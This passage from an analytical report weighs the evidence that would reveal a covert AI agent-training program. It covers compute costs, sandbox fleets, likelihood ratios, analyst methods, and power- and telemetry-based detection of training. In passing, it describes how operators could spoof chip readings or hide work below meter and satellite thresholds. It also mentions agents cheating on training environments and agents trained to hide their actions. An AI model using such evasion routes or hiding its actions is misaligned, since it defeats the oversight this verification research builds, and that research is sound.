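Generation takes a large share of the chips' time, although it involves less arithmetic than learning. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter (one the model uses for that token), and learning from it takes about six. But the model generates a rollout one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory for each token, so much of its arithmetic capacity can sit idle. During an update, the chip can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together.

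For Xiaomi's larger model, rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning, weight updates for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. Generation makes up more than half the cost only if it includes grading, which is also done by a model that produces text. Most of Amazon's runs used 16 AI chips, eight for learning and eight for generation, and its largest campaign also split its chips evenly.

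A company that sells an assistant generates text for customers as well as for training, often with the same technology. DeepSeek, for example, trains a small drafting module that speeds up generation by proposing several tokens at once for the main model to check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the module accelerates both the company's online service and its training rollouts. Serving customers is therefore an obvious innocent explanation for heavy generation at such a company.

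Developers rarely publish the share of all their computation that goes to reinforcement learning, but Xiaomi gives enough for an estimate. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. The larger model has 42 billion active parameters, so training the base model on 30 trillion tokens took about

6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations.

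If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second and cost $2 an hour (both illustrative figures), the base model would have cost about $10.5 million, and reinforcement learning would be a fifth of the combined total. For the smaller model, the share would be 13%. The larger model's share would fall to 11% if the chips worked half as efficiently and rise to 33% if they worked twice as efficiently. These estimates exclude mid-training and failed experiments. A reinforcement-learning budget of 10–30% is thus compatible with declared product work, though two models from one company can't show how typical it is.

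### Why the sandboxes need ordinary processors

Inside a sandbox, the model runs compilers, tests, databases and browsers. These programs run on ordinary processors, while the model runs on AI chips. A sandbox also has to keep its files and running programs between commands, so it occupies memory even when idle.

Yan and colleagues describe Amazon's sandbox system. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's system, which consists of several units of the size shown here.

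| | Amazon | DeepSeek, one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 378 | About 160 |
| Processors | About 36,300 virtual processors | About 30,000 cores |
| Sandboxes created | 3.1 million in two weeks | About 3 million a day |
| Most sandboxes at once | 11,858 | About 380,000 |
| AI chips in use | Up to 432 | Not published |

Amazon normally reserves two virtual processors for each sandbox, usually equivalent to one physical core. At the peak, this came to about 23,700 virtual processors for at most 432 AI chips, or about 55 per chip if both peaks fell at the same time. DeepSeek puts about 13 sandboxes on each core, which works because most of them are idle at any moment. Some of its sandboxes also do much lighter work.

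An analyst can't estimate the number of rollouts from the number of processors, because the ratio between them differs by a factor of more than ten between two competent developers. A developer with few ordinary servers could also still be training agents on a large scale. DeepSeek's unit serves 3 million sandboxes a day from about 160 machines, and a medium-sized internet company might own that many for other reasons.

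The pattern of use is more distinctive, because training jobs request sandboxes in bursts. One Amazon campaign averaged 1.8 new sandboxes per second but reached 132 per second when two runs started together. A single DeepSeek job may request 32,000 sandboxes. A cloud provider could see these bursts, but companies that test their software automatically also start and discard many small machines at once.

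### How many developers show each feature

The next table shows how many of the five organisations have published accounts that document each feature. The counts are minimums, since a developer missing from a row may do the same thing without documenting it. The last column gives the highest likelihood ratio each count allows, which is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. It assumes the five are typical of developers without a covert program.

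| Feature | Documented at | Count | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps | All five | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Rollouts continue while the weights change | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Zhipu, Amazon | At least 4 of 5 | 1.25 |
| A mid-training stage | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Ohio State | At least 3 of 5 | 1.7 |
| Machine-made tasks or environments | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Ohio State | At least 3 of 5 | 1.7 |
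| Agent training beyond coding | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Ohio State | At least 3 of 5 | 1.7 |
| More than 10,000 sandboxes at once | DeepSeek, Amazon | At least 2 of 5 | 2.5 |
| Tasks from licensed vendors | Xiaomi | At least 1 of 5 | 5 |

The sample of five companies is small and not random. All five published because they train agents, so the first row had to be 5 of 5. That result applies to agent developers, not to software companies in general. Companies that publish may also differ from those that don't. The figure of 5 for licensed vendors is especially weak because companies have little reason to name their suppliers in a technical report, and the actual false-alarm rate could be much higher than one in five.

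Even so, the upper rows are evidence against treating these features as suspicious. *QUEST* (2026), from a group at Ohio State, covers mid-training, imitation of examples and reinforcement learning, all on fully synthetic tasks. The group thanks a state supercomputing centre for computing resources. Since a university laboratory uses the full sequence, a company's use of it is no sign of unusual ambition.

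### How unusual features became standard

Most of this development is recent. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes a base model that DeepSeek trained only on plain web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. At that time, an outsider who discovered a rival training on many machine-made workplaces would have had some reason to think the rival was doing something different.

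By December, DeepSeek was also training agents on general tasks generated by machine. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a test of 50 of these tasks to see whether they were hard enough to be useful. An experimental version of the model, which had practised as an agent only in search and coding environments, solved 12%, and the best competing commercial model solved at most 62%. DeepSeek then trained a model with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone, and it improved on three separate tests of tool use.

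Over the same period, Zhipu changed how it trained its models' agent abilities. For GLM-4.5, it repeatedly trained the model on its own outputs and scored final results. For the successor, it developed reinforcement learning in which the model learns continuously from long and varied interactions, as described in *GLM-5* (2026). Agentic and competitive coding make up 68% of the training tasks for Xiaomi's newer model, and the rest cover general tool use, design, following long contexts and security. By June 2026 DeepSeek was running hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

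To illustrate the effect on a likelihood ratio, suppose that 95% of covert programs use reinforcement learning in thousands of varied environments, and that this share stays constant. The prior probability of a covert program remains 1%.

| Practice among compliant agent developers (illustrative) | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after seeing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 0.05 | 19 | 16% |
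| Common | 0.50 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Standard | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.1% |

The covert programs behave identically in all three rows. An analyst who learned the ratio when the practice was unusual, and still uses it after the practice has become standard, will overstate the odds by a factor of 18. Every false-alarm rate therefore needs a date as well as a comparison group. DeepSeek changed its agent training this much within a year, so an estimate from two years ago may be worse than none, because analysts could mistake it for a current measurement.

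Raising the threshold, for example from thousands of sandboxes to hundreds of thousands, would lower the false-alarm rate for a while, but a threshold high enough to exclude most product companies would also miss a small covert laboratory. Most of Amazon's runs needed only 16 AI chips each, and a covert program could make a good deal of progress with runs of that size.

A tools-only rule could itself bring the false-alarm rate back down. None of the five organisations works under such a rule, and it might make some of their work illegal. By the estimate above, Xiaomi's larger base model would exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's proposed agreement more than sevenfold. Xiaomi also presents its work as a step towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning models that keep extending their own abilities. It put a version of that phrase in the title of a public report, though the phrase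 would look damning in a leaked memo.

If the rule made companies give up broad agent training, such training would again be strong evidence of a covert program. It is unclear how much of it they would give up. Xiaomi found that training its earlier model on coding tasks also improved its performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. So a company that wanted only a better coding assistant might end up with a more general agent, and a covert program could get part of the breadth it wanted from coding tasks alone. After the rule took effect, analysts would need to measure again how companies train agents, using companies that inspectors had checked.

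### What product work still doesn't need

Some practices appear in none of these accounts, but that is limited evidence that product developers avoid them. If one developer in five did something and always reported it, there would still be a 33% chance (0.8^5) that none of five accounts mentioned it. Developers are also unlikely to publish anything embarrassing. A technical or commercial reason to avoid a practice is better evidence that developers avoid it than its absence from their accounts.

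Developers have practical reasons to keep agents in training away from the real world. Outside services are slow, limit how often a program can use them, and can't be reset to the same starting point for the next attempt, so Xiaomi builds local imitations. DeepSeek allows selected connections, such as to a public library of Python software. Agents that place real orders, write to strangers or rent servers during training would be much harder to explain as product work. But an open internet connection is weak evidence of a covert program. Amazon's team once found that all six sandboxes it tested could reach the internet even though they were labeled as having no internet access, because only a modified version of its software installed the block.

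Product developers also have no use for an agent that learns to hide its actions from the people in charge. They work to prevent even the milder problem of models cheating on their tests. Xiaomi had an agent search its training environments for ways to cheat, repaired the environments until the agent found no more, and gave confirmed cheating no reward. Less than 2% of rollouts in the final run involved confirmed cheating. Deliberately rewarding concealment would be strong evidence of something other than product development, although safety researchers might do it on a small scale to study the problem.

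A covert program might not show either practice, because it has the same technical reasons to train in simulation as a permitted one, and its managers would presumably also want an agent that obeys them. Both signals may have very low false-alarm rates, but they would appear in perhaps a few per cent of covert programs, so their absence would hardly reassure an analyst.

Rollouts that run for days or weeks of active work are a less certain signal. They would be far longer than Xiaomi's average, and today's coding products don't seem to need them. But customers would pay for an assistant that can finish a week's work unattended, so developers have a reason to train for it as soon as they can afford to. An analyst could reasonably treat such rollouts as informative in late 2026, but should check regularly whether product companies have started using them.

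## Putting a number on a likelihood ratio

No one has a confirmed covert agent program to study, but analysts can still calculate the highest likelihood ratio a signal could have by dividing 1 by its false-alarm rate, the share of permitted developers who show it. The maximum is 1.25 for a signal that 80% of permitted developers show and 1.67 for one that 60% show. With prior odds of 1 to 99, a ratio of 1.25 raises the probability of a covert program from 1% to about 1.2%, so an analyst can drop the first signal without estimating how often covert programs show it.

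The true ratio may be well below the ceiling, and even below 1. Suppose 80% of permitted developers describe their agent training in public but only 20% of covert programs do, because the rest prefer to avoid attention. The ceiling is still 1.25, but the ratio is 0.25, so a public description would be evidence against a covert program.

A ceiling calculated from only a few companies is imprecise. Three of the five developers in the previous section documented agent training beyond coding, which gave a ceiling of 1.7. But the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the count) runs from 15% to 95%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.06 to 6.8. If 18 of 30 companies showed the feature, the proportion would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 41–77% and the ceiling to between 1.3 and 2.5. A survey of 30 companies is therefore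 enough to establish that a common signal is weak, but is much less useful for establishing that a rare signal is strong.

### When no compliant company shows the signal

Suppose an analyst checks 30 compliant companies and none of them shows a signal. It is tempting to put the false-alarm rate at zero, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite. But if the true rate is p, the probability that none of n randomly chosen companies shows the signal is

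(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 30 companies, that is 10% (exactly, 9.5%). The count is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. If half of all covert programs show the signal, the analyst can confidently claim a ratio of only about 5.

The table shows how slowly this improves. The five-company row uses the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for very small samples.

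| Compliant companies checked, none with the signal | Highest false-alarm rate compatible with the count | Ratio supported if the hit rate is 50% | Ratio supported if the hit rate is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 3% | 17 | 33 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 100 | 200 |

These are cautious figures, not best guesses. An analyst who considered every false-alarm rate equally likely before checking the 30 companies would expect a rate of 1/32, or about 3%, afterward, which gives a ratio of 16. Another reasonable starting assumption would give a ratio of 30. Unlike these estimates, the cautious figures come mainly from the data.

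The rule also assumes that the analyst would have seen the signal if it had been there. Thirty companies count as 30 if they have been inspected, but may count for very little if they have merely published nothing about the practice.

### Ratios of 100 or more

With a hit rate of 50%, a likelihood ratio of 100 requires a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. To support that rate by counting, an analyst would have to check 600 compliant developers and find the signal in none of them. There may not be 600 comparable developers, and those that exist copy each other's methods, so they aren't independent cases.

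Anyone who claims a ratio that high therefore needs a causal argument for why an organisation without a covert program would almost never produce the signal. The argument has to cover every innocent way the signal could arise. For example, if the signal is an agent that has learned to hide its actions, an analyst would have to estimate how many safety researchers train such agents for study, and judge whether inspectors could recognise that work as research.

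Inspectors' mistakes also limit the ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1 in 10,000 compliant organisations trains agents to hide their actions, that half of covert programs do, and that inspectors wrongly report such training in 1% of the organisations that don't do it. The training itself has a ratio of 5,000, but the analyst has only the inspectors' report, which has a ratio of about 50 because nearly all reports about compliant organisations are errors. A second inspection by different people could raise the ratio a good deal, provided the two teams wouldn't make the same mistake.

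The CIA's case about the Iraqi tubes was a causal argument of this kind, and its gap was that rockets used the same alloy. People who do the innocent work are best placed to find such gaps, so an analyst who believes that no product team would ever do something should ask several product engineers why a team might do it.

### Asking experts for the hit rate

The ceiling and the rule of three apply to the false-alarm rate. One way to estimate the hit rate is structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting numbers from experts. The experts would be people who have trained agents and people who have run or uncovered secret projects. Each independently estimates how many of 100 stand-alone covert programs would show a given signal within a year, with a low and a high figure. They then read each other's reasons and revise their estimates, and the organiser averages the results.

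Experts have a discouraging record at this sort of task. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of forecasting with almost the same title as Heuer's book, describes earlier research in which experts answered questions from the standpoint of 1988, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate in the 1990s, warns in his foreword to Heuer's book that expertise doesn't protect people from common errors of reasoning and can make their effects worse, because experts are more confident and others trust them more.

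*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training modestly improved forecasters' accuracy scores, by 6–11%, over four years of tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Those forecasters eventually learned whether they were right, but no one may ever learn how many covert agent programs bought their chips through a shell company.

An organiser can partly compensate by including questions that have known answers. After a confidential survey of compliant developers, for instance, the organiser could ask the experts to estimate how many of those developers rent sandboxes. If an expert's ranges miss the true figure half the time, the organiser should widen that expert's ranges for the hit rates too. This identifies overconfident experts, but it doesn't prove that someone who knows product companies also understands covert ones.

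It also matters whether experts estimate the strength of the evidence or the final probability. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The participants had first stated how far they would trust each kind of evidence. Applying Bayes' rule to those answers gave probabilities on average 33 percentage points from an even chance. The participants' own probabilities, once adjusted to add up to 100%, were only 13 points from it, so they had moved much less than their own view of the evidence required.

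The organiser should therefore ask the experts for the hit rate and do the multiplication for them, rather than ask how strongly a signal suggests a covert program. Counting cases instead of quoting percentages may also help. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier test in which intelligence analysts estimated the probabilities of two alternatives and then chose one. Only 53% consistently chose the alternative they had called more probable, but 83% did so after brief training with diagrams that divide a population into counted groups.

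### Testing analysts on mock programs

A blind exercise replaces some of this opinion with observation. Suppose 60 product teams from several companies agree to take part, and the organiser picks 20 at random. Each of the 20 gets a budget and instructions to prepare a general agent program without outsiders noticing, while the other 40 continue their normal work. The mock programs only need to buy, hire and use chips as a real program would. The organiser can have them train something harmless, since producing a capable agent might be illegal under a tools-only rule.

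The mock teams should be chosen at random, because teams that volunteer to run a secret project might be more adventurous than the rest, and analysts could then learn to recognise adventurous teams instead of covert programs. The mock teams should also know which signals the analysts are looking for and earn a bonus for escaping notice, since a real program would have a strong reason to hide.

After about six months, the organiser collects the same records from all 60 teams and removes the names. Some analysts check each file for each signal, using definitions they wrote beforehand so that they can't choose a threshold, such as a number of sandboxes, to fit these particular teams. Other analysts read each complete file and estimate the probability that it belongs to a mock program.

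Suppose 14 of the 20 mock programs and 3 of the 40 product teams show a signal (all figures in this exercise are illustrative). The hit rate is 70%, the false-alarm rate is 7.5% and the likelihood ratio is 9.3. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 29. An exercise of this size could distinguish a useful signal from a worthless one, but it couldn't rank five useful ones.

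The organiser can assess the analysts who give probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a mock program and 0 for a product team. Lower scores are better. A probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the file belongs to a mock program and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident errors are penalised heavily. According to the 2015 forecasting study, the need to track accuracy systematically is a key theme of the National Academy of Sciences report *Intelligence Analysis* (Fischhoff and Chauvin, 2011).

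The scoring also has to separate an analyst's skill from their readiness to flag. One analyst might flag 18 of the 20 mock programs and 20 of the 40 product teams, while another flags 10 mock programs and 2 product teams. The first analyst finds more programs, but their flags have a likelihood ratio of 1.8, compared with 10 for the second analyst's.

Ten of the second analyst's 12 flags are correct, partly because a third of the teams in the exercise were mock programs. If only 1% of real organisations run covert programs, a flag from the same analyst would be right about 9% of the time. The organiser should therefore report the two rates, which carry over to other settings better than the proportion of correct flags does.

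The false-alarm rate from such an exercise is more reliable than the hit rate because it comes from 40 real product teams, although they may behave a little more carefully because they know someone is watching. The hit rate comes from 20 mock programs that run for months rather than years on a small budget, and no one in them risks prison. It could overstate the chance of detecting a careful government program and understate the chance of detecting one that has had five years to make mistakes.

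Running the exercise would still be better than trying untested signals on real companies. A volume from National Academies Press describes the case of voice-stress analysis, a supposed method of detecting lies. Intelligence agencies mostly avoided it for lack of evidence, but law enforcement did not. The volume recommends carefully testing whether and when such a technology works before evaluating it in the field.

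### Learning from covert programs in other fields

Covert weapons programmes, such as the nuclear programme that Iraq concealed before 1991, had real reasons to hide. But analysts know mainly about the discovered ones, which distorts the hit rates. Suppose half of 10 covert programmes buy through shell companies, and investigators discover 80% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. They will find four programmes with shell companies and one without. The hit rate among these five known cases is 80%, but the true rate is 50%. Programmes that came to light for unrelated reasons, such as a new government declaring them, give a less biased estimate.

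The number of cases is also small. If four of five known programmes showed a signal, the 95% interval for the hit rate would run from 28% to over 99%, even without the distortion.

Technical signals transfer poorly between fields. A uranium program needs equipment that few other industries buy, but an agent program needs the same chips and engineers as a coding-assistant company. History is probably more useful for signals that depend on how people keep secrets, such as how often insiders talk and how long cover stories last. For those, a historical rate with a wide range is a better starting point than an expert's unaided guess, and experts can then adjust it.

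### Whether Heuer's matrix improves judgement

Analysts who find this too laborious might use Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Niemoczynski calls the most commonly used of the structured techniques that intelligence agencies teach. The analyst rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix, then adds up only the inconsistent evidence and favors the hypothesis with the lowest total. In the usual scoring, a signal that is "very consistent" with a covert program and "neutral" for product work adds nothing to either total, although its likelihood ratio could be high.

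*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. A random half learned ACH in a half-day session and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. All 50 had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also received 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that each fact applied to.

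If the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives the Conda, who are 30% of the population, a probability of 46%, and the Dengo, who are 45% of it, a probability of 31%. These figures imply that the 12 facts together favour the Conda over the Dengo by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2, so an analyst would need to account for the sizes of the tribes.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
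| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. ACH made analysts pay more attention to diagnosticity, but nearly all of those who used it left out the prior odds, which aren't part of the method. Only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed its rule of counting only the inconsistent evidence.

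In the same experiment, the 50 analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, so these results aren't independent confirmation. Karvetski and Mandel summarise the ACH group's probabilities as less coherent and marginally less accurate. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

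ACH users were much better at recognising useful facts. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with an objective measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group, but the users who rated the facts best were hardly more accurate than the rest. Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across all 50 analysts cut the error by 61%, though much of that gain came from averaging, which also reduces the error of random answers.

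In Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment, some of the graduates used ACH on the graffiti cases and the rest used no particular technique. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment tested whether people's judgements were consistent with each other, not whether they were accurate. The ACH users did no better on any of the tests. When two cases had the same structure but different details, the ACH users' probabilities differed by 22 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 18.

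ACH users also gave weight to evidence that deserved none. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, their claim should favour neither hypothesis, but on average it had about 32% of the effect of perfectly reliable evidence. This estimate is rough because people's ratings varied widely. If analysts of agent programs make the same mistake, a few signals that nearly every developer shows could outweigh one informative signal.

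Karvetski and Mandel cite another experiment in which ACH users rated two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and did so more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. Training environments, long rollouts and specialist engineers also overlap, but a matrix gives each its own row.

### What the method's defenders can say

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it especially for controversial issues, because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered. The experiments on probabilities don't test that benefit. A government that accuses a company of running a covert program will have to explain its reasoning, so a matrix that others can check would be valuable even if it didn't make the analyst more accurate.

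Heuer also says he developed ACH to analyze deception. The British experiment excluded deception by telling the analysts that the captured man had taken a truth serum. It also gave them the four hypotheses. In real cases, analysts often go wrong because they never listed the right explanation, and the first step of ACH is meant to prevent this.

Some evidence also favours ACH. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in 2000 and found that it had a significant advantage. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, but only among those with no analytic experience. They consider this and other early studies too small to settle much. Niemoczynski calls Dhami and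 colleagues' own study the only proper empirical one. That claim is too strong, given Karvetski and Mandel's larger experiment, but the literature is thin.

Defenders could add that a test barely tests the scoring rule if 20 of 25 people ignored it. Dhami and colleagues answer that they wanted to know how ACH works in practice, and that real problems should be harder for the method than a neat puzzle because their evidence is vague and unreliable. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but less convincing for detecting deception and thinking of hypotheses, which the puzzle left out. Some also recommend ACH for groups, to make disagreements clearer and less personal, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for this either way.

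In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce note that American agencies don't systematically evaluate these techniques, and suggest controlled experiments under realistic conditions. The blind exercise could be such an experiment if half the analysts used ACH on the files and the other half estimated hit rates and false-alarm rates.

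Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence favours keeping the matrix and dropping its scoring. Analysts can list the rival explanations in the columns and put a probability in each cell. A British defence manual comes close to this, according to Dhami and colleagues. Analysts using it estimate how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, but then convert each estimate to a score from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. Anything less than 10% likely scores 0, so the scale loses information about the rare signals that could be most useful. A signal with a false-alarm rate of 9% would get the same score for product work as one with a rate of 0.1%, although the highest possible likelihood ratios are 11 and 1,000.

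### Stating the ratio

A single number such as "a ratio of 5" doesn't show where the estimate came from or how wrong it could be. This illustrative entry contains what another analyst would need to check or update the estimate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | Inspectors find a large training project that the company has left unexplained through two product launches |
| Kind of covert program | Hidden inside a company |
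| Comparison group | 60 declared agent developers that inspectors have checked |
| Period and date | Two years up to October 2026 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% (6 of 60), 95% interval 3.8–20.5%, from a count |
| Hit rate | 50%, range 30–70%, from eight experts |
| Likelihood ratio | 5, range 1.5–18 |

The lower end of the ratio's range is the lowest hit rate divided by the highest false-alarm rate, and the upper end is the highest hit rate divided by the lowest false-alarm rate. This range is somewhat too wide, because the two rates are unlikely to be at these opposite extremes together. A computer simulation would give a narrower range, but anyone can check the division by hand. The extra width is also a reasonable allowance for errors that the intervals don't include, such as experts all sharing the same mistaken idea of a covert program.

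Both rates have to cover the same period. If 5% of compliant companies show a signal in any one year, independently of other years, about 23% will show it at least once in five years. An analyst who searches five years of records but uses the one-year false-alarm rate will make the signal look several times more informative than it is. The rates also depend on the date, because common practice changes, as it did at DeepSeek.

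With prior odds of 1 to 99, the entry's range puts the probability of a covert program between about 1.5% and 15%. If an analyst would take the same next step at either end, the estimate is good enough. If not, it makes sense to work on the less certain rate. Here that is the false-alarm rate, because its highest plausible value is more than five times its lowest, while the experts' highest hit rate is little more than twice their lowest. If the analyst checked 240 companies instead of 60 and still found the signal in 10% of them, the range for the ratio would narrow to between 2 and 11, with no new information about covert programs.

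## Compute signals

Permitted agent developers and covert programs both have large data centres, use a lot of power, train models and run long rollouts, so most compute signals have likelihood ratios close to 1. The ratio is higher when inspectors find something that contradicts the operator's declaration, such as an unregistered data centre or chip-hours that no declared project explains.

The table compares covert programs with permitted developers that train their own agents. The rates are illustrative judgements unless marked as derived. Each ratio's range comes from dividing opposite extremes of the two rates, as in the example entry at the end of the previous section.

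| Signal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centre above 10 megawatts | 40–80% | 40–80% | 0.5–2 |
| Heavy power use day and night | 60–90% | 60–90% | 0.7–1.5 |
| Chip readings that indicate training | 99% (derived) | 99% (derived) | 1.0 (up to 1.9 in a wider group) |
| Rollouts averaging over 100,000 tokens | 70–95% | 50–90% | 0.8–1.9 |
| Rollouts with over a day of active work | 10–40% | 2–45% (upper limit derived) | 0.2–20 |
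| AI chips alongside thousands of sandboxes on ordinary processors | 80–95% | 70–95% | 0.8–1.4 |
| Undeclared data centre above 10 megawatts | 5–30% | 1–5% | 1–30 |
| Many unexplained chip-hours, before follow-up | 40–80% | 30–70% | 0.6–2.7 |
| Many unexplained chip-hours, after follow-up | 30–70% | 3–15% | 2–23 |

The hit rates in the last two rows cover only programs hidden inside a declared company, because a stand-alone program has no declaration to check.

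### Buildings, cooling and power

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. An analyst can measure the cooling equipment and floor area in a satellite image, estimate the site's power from them, and then estimate how many chips that power could run. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, a hall with cooling for 50 megawatts could hold about 50,000. The true figure may be higher, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A company that has declared 5,000 H100-equivalents at such a site would need to explain the difference.

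An image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are used for. The same hall could serve a chatbot to customers, train a permitted coding assistant, do classified work or mine cryptocurrency. A program hidden inside a company would use the company's existing buildings, so the size of a declared data centre is almost no evidence either way.

A stand-alone program may not need a large building. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model would pay for 1.3 million chip-hours, or about 150 chips running for a year. A covert program that started from a downloaded model could do a run of that size over a year with roughly 150 kilowatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which the satellite-image classifier in the first section stopped finding data centres.

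An undeclared data centre above 10 megawatts is better evidence of a covert program, because few permitted developers have a reason to leave one off the register. Some may do so to protect a classified contract or a secret product, so the likelihood ratio could still be as low as 1, meaning the site is no evidence either way. Most covert programs would never build such a site, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that no program exists.

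Heavy power use, like size, can also reflect ordinary product work. Idle chips lose money, so any competent company tries to keep them busy day and night.

A precise meter might still be useful if it could measure how much computation took place, because inspectors could compare that with the declared amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine how closely it could do so. Their model of the energy a machine uses comes down to

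energy = (average energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and overhead also varies, so quite different amounts of computation can use the same energy.

Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the paper calculates the largest amount of undeclared computation that a perfect meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, which is possible because chips run some formats faster than others. The figure is deliberately cautious because it combines the least favourable value of each unknown, and real hardware may not reach them all at once. It falls to 0.059 when inspectors can also re-run the declared work at known settings and the operator accepts other restrictions. At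 a site with 10,000 chips, that would still leave room for undeclared work equal to the full capacity of 590 chips, about four times what the run described above would need.

### Detecting training

Inspectors who can take readings from chips can learn what kind of work the chips are doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second: power, temperature, how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the chip.

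The dataset contains readings from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 trained a model and 352 used a trained model to answer requests or process data (inference). The other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), learned to classify the work from features such as average power and regular fluctuations.

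One reason to expect compute signals to work is that learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. To learn, the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find out how to change each weight.

On runs it had not seen before, the classifier recognised 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. The likelihood ratio for training against other work is therefore

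0.9890 / 0.0306 ≈ 32

If training and other work were equally likely beforehand, one flag from the classifier would raise the probability of training to 97%. These figures are for undisguised work. In the hardest tests, the classifier detected only 43–87% of disguised training of a kind it had not seen, which would lower the likelihood ratio to between 14 and 28.

The result also assumes that nobody can tamper with the readings. They pass through software that the data centre's operator controls, so the operator could switch them off or substitute false values. Rahman and Tajdari say inspectors would need protected hardware to read the values, a signed channel to send them, and a way to check that the monitoring software is genuine.

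Even if no one has tampered with the readings, a single flag from continuous monitoring is weak evidence of training. The classifier labels each 30-second window, and a day has 2,880 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a chip that never trains would produce about 88 false flags a day. The share of windows flagged is a better signal, because it would be about 3% for a chip that never trains and 99% for one that always does.

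These signals do not distinguish a covert agent program from permitted product work. If both train models, each has a 98.9% chance of being flagged, so the likelihood ratio is 0.989 / 0.989 = 1.

The ratio is higher if the comparison group includes companies that build products on someone else's model. If half of the group trains nothing (an illustrative figure), the false-alarm rate is

0.5 × 0.989 + 0.5 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.51

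and the ratio is 1.9. But adding those companies has also halved the prior odds, so the analyst ends up with nearly the same probability as before.

The reading is more useful when it contradicts a declaration. Suppose a company declares that a site only serves finished models, and 5% of honest companies that declare this still do some training there, perhaps to adapt a model for a customer. The false-alarm rate is then 7.9%. If a covert program at such a site always trains, a reading that indicates training is about 13 times as likely from a covert program as from an honest company.

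Sensors outside the chip don't rely on software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updates the weights, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

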